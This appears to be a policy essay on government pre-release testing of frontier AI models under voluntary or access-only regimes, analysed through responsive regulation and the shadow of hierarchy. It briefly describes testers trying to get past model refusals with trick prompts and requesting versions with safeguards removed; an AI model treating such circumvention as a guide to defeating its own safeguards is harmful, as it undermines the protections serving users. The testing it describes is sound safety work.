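# Responsive regulation and the shadow of hierarchy in government AI testing without power to block a release

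## Government testing access without power to block a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The main American companies building the most capable ones, known as frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of data, then adjusts it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It then sells access to the model through its own servers or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy. Because the model's skills emerge from training and aren't programmed one by one, the developer finds out what a new model can do largely by testing it.

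In a pre-deployment test, testers set the model tasks before its release that stand in for a danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would need. They compare its performance with that of human experts or earlier models. They also test the safeguards by trying to get past the model's refusals with trick prompts. Testers want the refusals switched off when they measure what the model can do, because a model that declines a task looks much like one that cannot do it. They need the version that the public will get when they measure the safeguards. They then report on the model's capabilities and weaknesses. The model passes or fails only if someone has set a threshold beforehand and attached a consequence to it.

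Developers do most of this testing themselves, and some bring in private evaluators. Two government bodies also do it regularly: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Neither has regulatory powers. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025. The office's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a third name, but most documents about the office use the name CAISI. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the office concentrates on.

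A government can get to see a model before release on three kinds of terms:

- **Voluntary access.** The developer invites the testers in. It can refuse them, limit what they see or end the arrangement, and it can release the model whatever they find.
- **Compelled access without a veto.** The law obliges the developer to submit the model, or information about it, and punishes refusal. The decision to release stays with the developer.
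- **Access with a veto.** The government can stop or delay the release because of the results, as the US Food and Drug Administration can with a new drug.

An access-only regime is any arrangement, voluntary or compelled, in which the government has access to test a model but no veto over its release. Among AI laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a veto, because the European Commission can call for a model's restriction or withdrawal at the end of a written sequence of steps. If a law forbids a company to release a model because the company kept testers out, the ban is a penalty for refusing access rather than a veto, since the company can end it by letting the testers in, however badly the model then performs.

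### The voluntary arrangement in the United States

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the American agreements. CAISI, which is part of NIST within the Commerce Department, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the existing agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic and dated from 2024, and it counts all five major American developers as participants once the new agreements were signed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies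 may take part.

NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not name the developers or give a number. Its announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a response to a worrying result, and describes no duty to repair a fault, wait, or even reply.

CAISI's own position is insecure. In May it had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted, and bills to change that had not passed. One director lost the post after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. According to an Associated Press report that ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked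 to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report feared that findings would be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and influence.

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process is meant to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for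 up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" outside government, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work, while Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is only consulted.

The order allows testers up to 30 days with a model before it goes to the trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. A developer that gave them only two days would comply. The limit came out of a dispute with the industry. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reported that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

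Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This keeps anyone from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop Congress from passing one or an agency from using a power it holds under another law. Section 5(a) preserves the authority that the law already grants to departments and agencies. Executive orders routinely include this language, so its inclusion is not a hidden threat, but it left powers over exports and government purchasing untouched, and an export licence order followed in the same month. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who had been counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

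The agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. An official who confirmed the news for CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details either. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the starting date. In September a coalition from left and right called for the framework to be published. By then the large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, regarded this as a competitive favour to the large companies.

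The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a briefing from about the start of November. Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might help attackers too. But the terms of participation are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell when a developer fails to do what it agreed to.

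The administration's next step relied on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The arrangement gives government testers no new access, though an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may well find things out.

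### Two attempts at compulsion

The United States has tried mild compulsion once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing the largest models had to report their training plans, their measures for protecting the weights and the results of their own safety tests. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

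The order required companies to report to the government what they had found with their own methods, but it did not require them to admit government testers. The reporting duty did not make release depend on what the reports contained. It ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stronger version in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Section 4(a) would require developers to take part and to hand over on request whatever the programme needs, which may include the code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) would forbid anyone to deploy such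 a model without complying with 4(a), and deployment includes releasing an open-source model. Breaking either rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill makes deployment conditional on the developer's participation in testing, but it sets no test that a model must pass. The Department of Energy would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the next day. However, the bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the department to finish its tests or stop asking for material. An assertive secretary might argue that a developer who released a model halfway through testing had not participated, and so obtain a delay that works much like a veto. The bill's text leaves open whether a court would agree.

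The bill would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and its sponsors present it as a way of gathering evidence. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, made the day it was introduced, as the latest action. The idea also appears in a much longer draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which has sections under the same headings as the participation duty and the evaluation programme.

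### Three questions about any threat

Whether a sanction makes an access-only regime work depends on what "work" means. It could mean that the developer admits the testers, gives them enough to learn something, or acts on what they find.

A developer can admit government testers without giving them what they need to learn much or acting on what they find. Admission is the easiest step to observe and to grant, and all five of the main American developers have agreed to it. To learn something, testers need more, including enough time before the release date, a version without safeguards, and engineers who will explain odd results. Testers who get the public version two days before launch will learn very little. Acting on the findings is harder still, because it can mean rebuilding a safeguard or postponing a product while competitors release theirs.

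A fine for refusing access gives a company a reason to let testers in, but not to cooperate fully or act on their findings, because the fine no longer applies once they have access. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes somewhat further by also making it a violation to withhold the weights or code after a request. But a list of required materials cannot compel candour, and the bill attaches no consequence to ignoring the department's report. The voluntary agreements leave access, cooperation and the response to findings to the developer, and CAISI's influence on release decisions so far seems to have been small.

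### Two theories of why firms cooperate

Regulators in other fields have long worked with firms that know more than they do, and two bodies of theory try to explain when those firms cooperate. One is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. It holds that a regulator should start with persuasion and answer continued non-compliance with steadily harsher measures. They drew this as an enforcement pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the base and rare, severe sanctions, such as the loss of a licence, at the apex. Persuasion takes few resources and keeps firms sharing information, but in their account it works because the firm knows that non-compliance will lead to escalation. CAISI and UK AISI can use persuasion but have no harsher measures of their own. Those belong to other departments or to legislatures, and it is far from obvious that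 sanctions held by another body for another purpose can have the same effect.

The second theory concerns bargaining between the state and a whole industry. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote in the 1990s about negotiation in the shadow of hierarchy, in which parties reach agreements they would otherwise avoid because they know the state can impose a binding rule if the talks fail. Companies then regulate themselves, or accept a voluntary scheme, to avoid a statute they would like less. If the legislature is deadlocked or plainly unwilling to act, the threat is weak and the industry has little reason to concede much. Cooksey's remark about voluntary systems turning mandatory describes such a threat, but the fear of mandatory rules can also work against the testers. A developer that expects its test results to become evidence for a licensing law, an explicit aim of the Hawley-Blumenthal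 bill, has a reason to let the testers in but show them as little as it can.

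## How the enforcement pyramid is supposed to produce cooperation

In the 1980s most scholars of regulation thought that companies obey the law only under threat of punishment, while most inspectors relied on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator needs both and must know when to switch between them. They drew on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. The managers he met wanted to make money, but many also wanted to obey the law or look after their patients, and the same manager could act on different motives at different times. Managers who are thinking about money exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that punishes first insults managers who meant to comply, and its inspectors end up spending more time in court than inspecting mines.

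Ayres and Braithwaite's main example of an enforcement pyramid has six levels:

1. Persuasion, in which the inspector explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, usually a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Temporary suspension of the firm's licence, or closure of the plant.
6. Permanent revocation of the licence.

The width of each level of the pyramid shows how often the regulator uses it. Fines and prosecutions work by changing the firm's incentives. Revoking a firm's licence works even if the firm ignores penalties, because it can no longer operate. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would be a veto over release, so an access-only regime lacks the usual apex by definition.

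In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1989), Braithwaite adds that his theory concerns the form of the pyramid and that other industries will need different measures. He and Ayres also describe a second pyramid for an industry as a whole, with self-regulation at the base. Above that, firms write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. At the top, the state writes the rules and punishes every breach automatically. Threats made by legislatures belong to this second pyramid.

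### Why a sanction that regulators hardly use matters

Suppose a firm receives a warning letter. If the worst that can follow is a small fine, the firm may sensibly ignore the letter and pay the fine. If refusing to comply after the fine leads to prosecution, and refusing after that puts its licence at risk, each refusal brings a heavier penalty than the last, so the firm does best to comply when it gets the letter. Ayres and Braithwaite use this escalation to answer a problem that Langbein and Kerwin raised in 1985. Where firms can negotiate over enforcement, a rational firm will stall even when compliance is cheap, because stalling postpones the cost and may win concessions. Penalties and inspections that increase while the firm stalls remove that gain.

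From this they predict that a regulator will win more cooperation if it has a wider range of sanctions and a more severe top sanction, and that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often the regulator will use it. Their evidence is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a television station, but both relied on hints and quiet conversations. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. Their powers could also have gone unused because they were too close to the industries they regulated.

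Regulators have to keep the threat of serious penalties in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite cite psychological experiments in which people kept to a rule longer when only slight pressure had made them follow it at first, and they advise regulators to use the least pressure that will work. They criticise the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) because its inspectors constantly imposed petty fines, which annoyed firms, but had no serious penalty in reserve.

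Their observations about information are the most relevant to AI testing. Inspectors who acted as friendly persuaders heard about problems they would never have found themselves, while tough enforcers learned little. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and point out the files that proved it. An engineer at a frontier developer could do the same for government testers. But the safety director spoke up because the inspector could make head office pay, and employees also inform on others partly to avoid punishment themselves. Both reasons are weaker when the regulator never punishes anyone.

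A regulator can sometimes win cooperation by appearing to have more power than it does. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were trivial, talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as though prosecution were inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this would last in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined firm could call the bluff. A regulator can also undermine its own bluff, as the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal may have done in 1987 when he publicly called his agency "a toothless tiger". CAISI and UK AISI would find it hard to bluff because their lack of regulatory powers is public knowledge.

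### Moving back down

Once a firm has put things right, the regulator must treat it as cooperative again. Otherwise a firm already facing prosecution gains nothing by reforming and may as well keep fighting. Braithwaite also sees a moral purpose in de-escalation, because a manager who gets a second chance is more likely to regard compliance as part of the job. The regulator keeps its records after forgiving a firm, so a firm that cheats again can expect a quicker response.

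Ayres and Braithwaite also describe firms that help to punish themselves so that they can return to normal sooner. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct. The companies agreed because they expected something worse if they refused.

### Public interest groups

When the same inspectors deal with the same few firms year after year, cooperation grows, but so does capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the firms it oversees. The usual remedies are to rotate staff and limit their discretion, but both make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. They would give it all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the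 right to sue or prosecute under the same law. The third party could then act against a cheating firm when the regulator won't, and expose a regulator that ignores cheating.

A firm might try to capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that rival groups, or rival candidates within the group, would then have a reason to replace its leaders. They worry more about groups that take cooperating firms to court. They blame this mostly on exclusion, because a group without information cannot tell a cooperative firm from a cheat and so attacks both. The argument is plausible, but one study they cite goes against it. In 1991, John Scholz compared OSHA enforcement across 34 states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that weak enforcement may have caused workers to get more involved, since Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints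 they filed.

Braithwaite goes further in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, arguing that money will capture and corrupt regulation if there is no third party. No outside group holds any of the three rights in the American testing arrangements.

### Scholz's repeated game

Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would always try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was convincing. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked why the 75 per cent don't take advantage of a lenient inspector. He modelled the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither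 cheated.

Scholz's example is a factory that emits hydrocarbons. The regulator can be flexible and accept any method that reduces the pollution, or it can insist on every legal requirement. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The figures for each outcome are the tons of pollution removed each year and the firm's annual cost in dollars. Scholz based the figures for mutual cooperation and mutual conflict loosely on two Californian cases and made up those for the other two outcomes.

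| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gets 25 more tons removed by insisting on every rule whatever the firm does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

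Repetition can change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's previous move. In the usual textbook example, a player gets 5 for exploiting the other side, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual conflict and 0 for being exploited. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to the next round compared with this one.

A firm that cheats once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 in this round and 0 in the next, when the regulator retaliates, instead of 3 in each. It gains 2 now and loses 3 later, so it gains nothing by cheating once if 3*w* is at least 2, or *w* is at least two-thirds. A firm that cheats in every round gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), while steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good once *w* reaches one-half. Ruling out both kinds of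 cheating therefore requires a *w* of at least two-thirds. With Scholz's pollution figures, the firm saves $1 million by cheating once and loses $2 million in the next round, so a *w* of one-half is enough.

The weight *w* combines how likely the firm thinks another round is with how much less it values a later payoff than one today.

### What a round is when models come out every few months

In AI testing, a round is most naturally one pre-deployment test. The developer decides how much to show, the testers decide how to respond, and the model goes on sale. Each round includes smaller moves, such as a request for a version without safeguards or an argument over a draft report. Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing-home inspections in the same way. Inspectors visit, negotiate a report and a plan of action, check on the plan over the next month or two, and then stay away for a year or more.

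A developer that submits four models a year plays a round every three months. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a payoff three months away keeps about 98 per cent of its value. The weight on the next round is that figure multiplied by the developer's estimate of the chance of another test on similar terms, so it stays above two-thirds if the estimate is at least 68 per cent. If the developer submits only its one big release of the year and treats the rest as minor updates, the estimate has to be about 73 per cent. Fast release schedules should therefore make cooperation easier in this model, although they make testing harder in practice. Whether there will be another round is less certain, because CAISI has no permanent legal standing and either side can end the arrangement.

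The rounds also have to be similarly important. Suppose one release is so valuable commercially that exploiting the testers is worth 8 instead of 5. The developer then gains 5 now and loses 3 in the next round, and the gain outweighs the loss for any value of *w*. The regulator would need a longer or harsher response than tit-for-tat provides, which is one reason to want a pyramid.

Retaliation also has to come quickly. If the testers take two rounds to discover that a developer hid something, the required weight rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and access to information, so discovery could be slow.

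All these calculations assume that the regulator can hurt a firm that cheats. In Scholz's game, the regulator retaliates by enforcing the law strictly, which costs the firm another $2 million. A testing body without sanctions can't retaliate this way. Unless the developer loses something else it values, such as the testers' expertise, it can cheat and collect 5 in every round, whatever the value of *w*.

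### Tests of the theory

Researchers took a long time to test whether regulators behave like this and whether firms respond as predicted. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator becomes tougher or milder as the firm's conduct changes. In the "restorative justice" version, it relies more on dialogue and repairing the harm. Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived an enforcement agency's reactions and counter-reactions from the start of an investigation to its end.

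One study of firms' perceptions found little tit-for-tat enforcement in practice. Where it did occur, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. For the restorative version, there was clearer evidence of an effect on attitudes and none of an effect on behaviour. If the same holds for AI, escalating threats might get testers access to a company and its model weights, but do less to secure the candour they need from its staff. This is a large extrapolation from a single study of perceptions.

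Parker and Nielsen also studied Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, and found more support for the theory there. Firms that saw the ACCC purely as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair also improved their attitudes, roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. But only a minority of firms saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

Problems with the pyramid may come from inspectors' working conditions and from how firms perceive inspectors. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) reports, based on observation, interviews and a survey, that inspectors treated similar cases differently and that obstacles kept them from using the enforcement style they thought fitted best. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. Government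 AI testers could have the same problem, because a developer's lawyers may take a routine technical question as the start of an investigation.

Scholz's study of 34 states offers the most direct evidence for the theory's effect on results. He found that OSHA enforcement prevented more injuries where inspectors were generally cooperative and concentrated firm action on the worst companies. Together, the studies suggest that responsive enforcement can work, but that regulators rarely manage it even when they can use every level of the pyramid themselves.

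### Objections and replies

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that the pyramid focuses too narrowly on whether a firm is cooperating. A regulator must also consider how managers understand the rules, what its own institution can do, how its tools affect one another, and whether the regime is achieving its purpose. One government department they discuss deployed its staff and resources so rigidly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. The objection applies to AI because a developer may leave a weakness in place when nobody knows how to remove it. A harsher penalty would then help only by making the developer hold the model back.

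Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that they never offered a fixed programme. They call responsiveness an attitude, say that the best strategy depends on context and history, and recommend expert advice for a firm that fails out of incompetence. This narrows the disagreement but creates a problem for the pyramid, which works because firms can foresee what will happen if they refuse. The more the regulator's response depends on context, the harder it is to foresee.

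Another objection concerns the presumption in favour of persuasion. A regulator that tries persuasion first must accept that it will sometimes fail. That is acceptable for a blocked fire exit, which a second visit can fix, but not where the first failure may kill thousands of people. Publishing a model's weights is an especially awkward case, because nobody can recall the copies and no later escalation will undo the release.

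Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as only a presumption, and he and Ayres accept that it fails against a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. They also accept that some offences are so lucrative that no penalty will deter them, and that the regulator must then stop the firm from operating. A regulator can also begin strictly and relax later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who used this "inversed" pyramid for new energy efficiency requirements and became more flexible once they knew how firms were behaving and what they planned. These answers work well for a regulator with strong powers, but a testing body in an access-only regime has to begin with persuasion because it has no stricter measures available.

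Ayres and Braithwaite themselves discuss the problem of a regulator that has a mild measure and an extreme one but nothing in between. A broadcasting authority whose only real power is to take a station off the air will almost never use it, because neither politicians nor the public would accept that for an ordinary offence. The station knows this and ignores the threat. They compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no army, and to juries that acquit rapists when the penalty is death. A harsher maximum sanction would be even harder to use.

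Most disputes over AI testing are likely to be ordinary ones, such as a developer giving the testers four days instead of the two weeks they asked for, or sending an engineer who cannot answer their questions. Nobody would ban a model or cut off a company's exports for that. Adverse publicity might partly meet the need for a milder sanction, since Braithwaite's earlier research with Brent Fisse found that executives cared deeply about their company's reputation even when bad publicity did not threaten profits. Proposals for other intermediate sanctions exist, but someone would need the power to impose them.

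### The pyramid in an access-only regime

The table sets out the measures that could stand behind government testing in the United States and Britain, with the apex at the top.

| Measure | Who controls it | Does the testing body control it? |
|---|---|---|
| A law that gives the government a veto over releases | Congress or Parliament | No |
| An export licence requirement for a developer's model | Export control officials, who in the United States belong to the Commerce Department | No |
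| Exclusion from government contracts | The departments that buy AI services | No |
| A fine for refusing access or withholding material | Nobody under the voluntary agreements; the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create one | No |
| A public report of a bad result or of poor cooperation | The testing body, if its agreements and its political superiors allow it | Partly |
| A private written warning | The testing body | Yes |
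| Persuasion and technical advice | The testing body | Yes |

The order of the pyramid's upper levels depends on the company. Losing government contracts may hardly affect a developer that sells mostly to domestic consumers, but it could hurt one with a large defence business more than an export restriction would. The veto differs from the other sanctions because it would apply to every developer, including those that had cooperated, and would end the access-only regime.

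The testing body fully controls only the two lowest levels. Its control over the third is weak, at least in the United States, where CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, one agency decides when to escalate, or at least when to ask a court to, and the firm can foresee the next step. To go above the third level, government testers would have to persuade another department to act on a finding it did not make, against a company whose products it may be using. CAISI and the export control officials at least work in the same department, but NIST's announcement of the testing agreements mentions no procedure for passing a case from one to the other.

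## How the threat of legislation produces cooperation

Congress or Parliament would have to pass a law to create the veto at the top of that pyramid. The theory of the shadow of hierarchy explains why developers may respond to the prospect of such a law long before anyone votes on it.

Scharpf (1991), in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* ("The state's capacity to act at the end of the twentieth century"), began by observing that the modern state seldom simply gives orders. In Germany, specialists in the political parties worked out social policy with unions, employers, churches and local authorities before the cabinet and parliament ratified it. Health and energy policy were made in much the same way. Scharpf disagreed with the many scholars who saw this as the decay of the state. He thought that bargaining could serve the public as well as command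 could, and that both often failed.

Orders from a government serve the common good only if the government knows enough and wants that outcome. Bargaining can work even among selfish parties, because those who gain from a plan can compensate those who lose. But the parties must exchange information honestly to find the best plan, and each has a reason to bluff and hold out for a good share of the benefits. For example, a developer that explains frankly how its safeguards fail helps the testers find a sensible repair, but also gives the government grounds for making the developer pay for it.

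The state's power to decide alone eases this difficulty. In Scharpf's "negotiations in the shadow of hierarchy", a government could impose a rule if it had to, but strongly prefers agreement because it lacks information or wants to avoid a political fight. The other side knows that holding out may end in an imposed rule, so it has less to gain from stubbornness, and practical proposals matter more. Scharpf adds that this works even if the imposed rule would be worse for everyone, including the government. He mentions that after the European Community's Council of Ministers gained the power to decide by qualified majority, ministers still decided unanimously but did so faster, presumably because a minister who held out could now be outvoted.

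*ガバナンス・ネットワークと「ヒエラルキーの影」* (Kazama, 2021), a Japanese review of work on governance networks and the shadow of hierarchy, traces the idea to research that Scharpf did with Renate Mayntz in the 1970s on German federal ministries. Units that disagreed could appeal to their minister, but a minister has time for only a few disputes. The units usually settled matters themselves, roughly as the minister would have, because they knew what the minister would support. Scharpf later applied the same reasoning to private companies. In German environmental policy, the state let an industry regulate itself as long as this worked, and held strict legislation in reserve in case it didn't.

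Kazama doubts that the reasoning carries over from ministries to industry networks. Ministry officials talk to their superiors constantly, so they learn what the minister wants and tell the minister what is feasible. He sees no comparable conversation between a state and an industry network. Frontier developers talk to politicians, but what they hear from one senator or White House adviser is a poor guide to what a legislature would pass, so they have to guess whether a law would come and what it would contain.

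### Strong states, weak states and the reason to bargain

The shadow of hierarchy requires a state that could act alone but would prefer not to. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) examines the resulting paradox in countries whose governments are too weak to make and enforce binding rules. A state that can easily legislate has less reason to bargain, and companies may see little reason to contribute to what it can provide by itself. A weak state badly needs the companies' help but cannot threaten them if they refuse. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) adds that weak governments also hesitate to cooperate with companies because they fear capture.

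Scharpf's remark about information suggests how a government can be strong enough to threaten legislation and still want a bargain. It may have the votes to pass a law on AI testing but not know what the law should require, since developers know far more about their models. That ignorance also makes the bargain hard to police. One hypothesis in Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008) is that the more technically complex a field is, the less control a government has over those it relies on.

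Börzel and Risse argue that other pressures can substitute for the shadow of hierarchy where the state is weak. Börzel lists four, which she calls the shadows of anarchy, of external hierarchy, of the market and of community. Companies may cooperate because they fear a complete breakdown of order, because an outside power could compel them, because customers demand good conduct, or because local norms require it. Kazama notes that multinational companies may also bring with them the practices they follow at home. For a frontier developer, the fear of a disaster that discredits the whole industry would be a kind of shadow of anarchy, and a foreign market with stricter rules would be an external hierarchy.

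A state can also offer things that nobody else has. Scharpf observes that companies have a reason to deal with the state when they need its legal powers or other resources to solve their own problems. If they can reach their goals without it, they will negotiate only when offered strong positive incentives. Testers who know from classified intelligence how attackers work therefore have something useful to offer developers. A developer has a reason to give them access even when no bill is expected, but little reason to delay a product because of their findings.

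Annette Töller, whose 2017 article on the pharmaceutical industry Kazama discusses, goes further and calls the shadow of hierarchy little more than a metaphor. She argues that states threaten to regulate because they lack the capacity to do it, and that companies respond to pressure from consumers, the media and campaigners. This is a serious objection for AI testing, because a developer might cooperate publicly either to protect its reputation or to avoid legislation. Even if all five main American developers admit testers, we can't tell from that which motive led them to do so. If it was reputation, the failure of a bill in committee could have little effect on their cooperation.

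### A threat against an industry

In an enforcement pyramid, a firm's punishment depends on its own conduct. A legislative threat, by contrast, comes from a body that does not inspect firms, and any resulting law usually applies to the whole industry, including firms that cooperated. A firm therefore can't fully protect itself by behaving well, and it may behave badly and still avoid legislation because other firms behaved better.

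A regulator can return to persuasion once a firm reforms, but a legislature needs another vote, and possibly another decade, to repeal a statute. Once the legislature has passed the law, it has no threat left unless it can threaten a stricter one.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl define hierarchy as the legislative and executive decisions that steer government action. The shadow of hierarchy can include inducements as well as threats. Firms that face a threat of legislation consider how likely it is to pass and what form it would take. The studies Héritier and Lehmkuhl introduce, mostly of European Union policy, suggest that a threat does more to start cooperation than to keep it going.

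*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines the clearest case, environmental self-regulation by the makers of paper and of PVC, a common plastic. The plastics industry acted to avoid a law, and the paper industry to avoid a stricter one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then did not strictly monitor the schemes or punish failure. The plastics scheme was ineffective. The paper scheme did better, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl attribute to strong market incentives. The threat of an AI bill might likewise persuade developers to sign a testing agreement but have little effect on what they do with the results.

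The European Commission relied on the Florence Energy Forum, where regulators and companies discussed the electricity market, but it always kept the option of acting itself, under energy law or competition law, if the talks stalled. Burkard Eberlein, who studied the forum, calls this a double shadow of hierarchy. The forum produced workable guidelines for a complicated industry but had less success when the parties disagreed about who should bear the costs. AI testers can likewise expect companies to agree more readily on how to measure a model's hacking ability, which is largely a technical matter, than on postponing a launch, which would lose one company sales.

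Governments sometimes avoid using their power because doing so would undermine the arrangement. The European Commission and the Council could decline to endorse agreements between European employers and unions, but in practice they could seldom refuse without making future talks less credible. Stijn Smismans, who studied this dialogue, concluded that it looked like "not-too-effective governance in the absence of government".

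A threat to legislate is weaker when the government is divided. In the paper and plastics cases, the Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation while its enterprise department favoured self-regulation, which made the threat less believable. Héritier and Lehmkuhl take this as support for the general hypothesis that conflict among those in charge weakens their control. There is a similar contrast in the United States, where the June 2026 executive order disclaims mandatory licensing while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for recommendations on it.

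### Economic models of the threat

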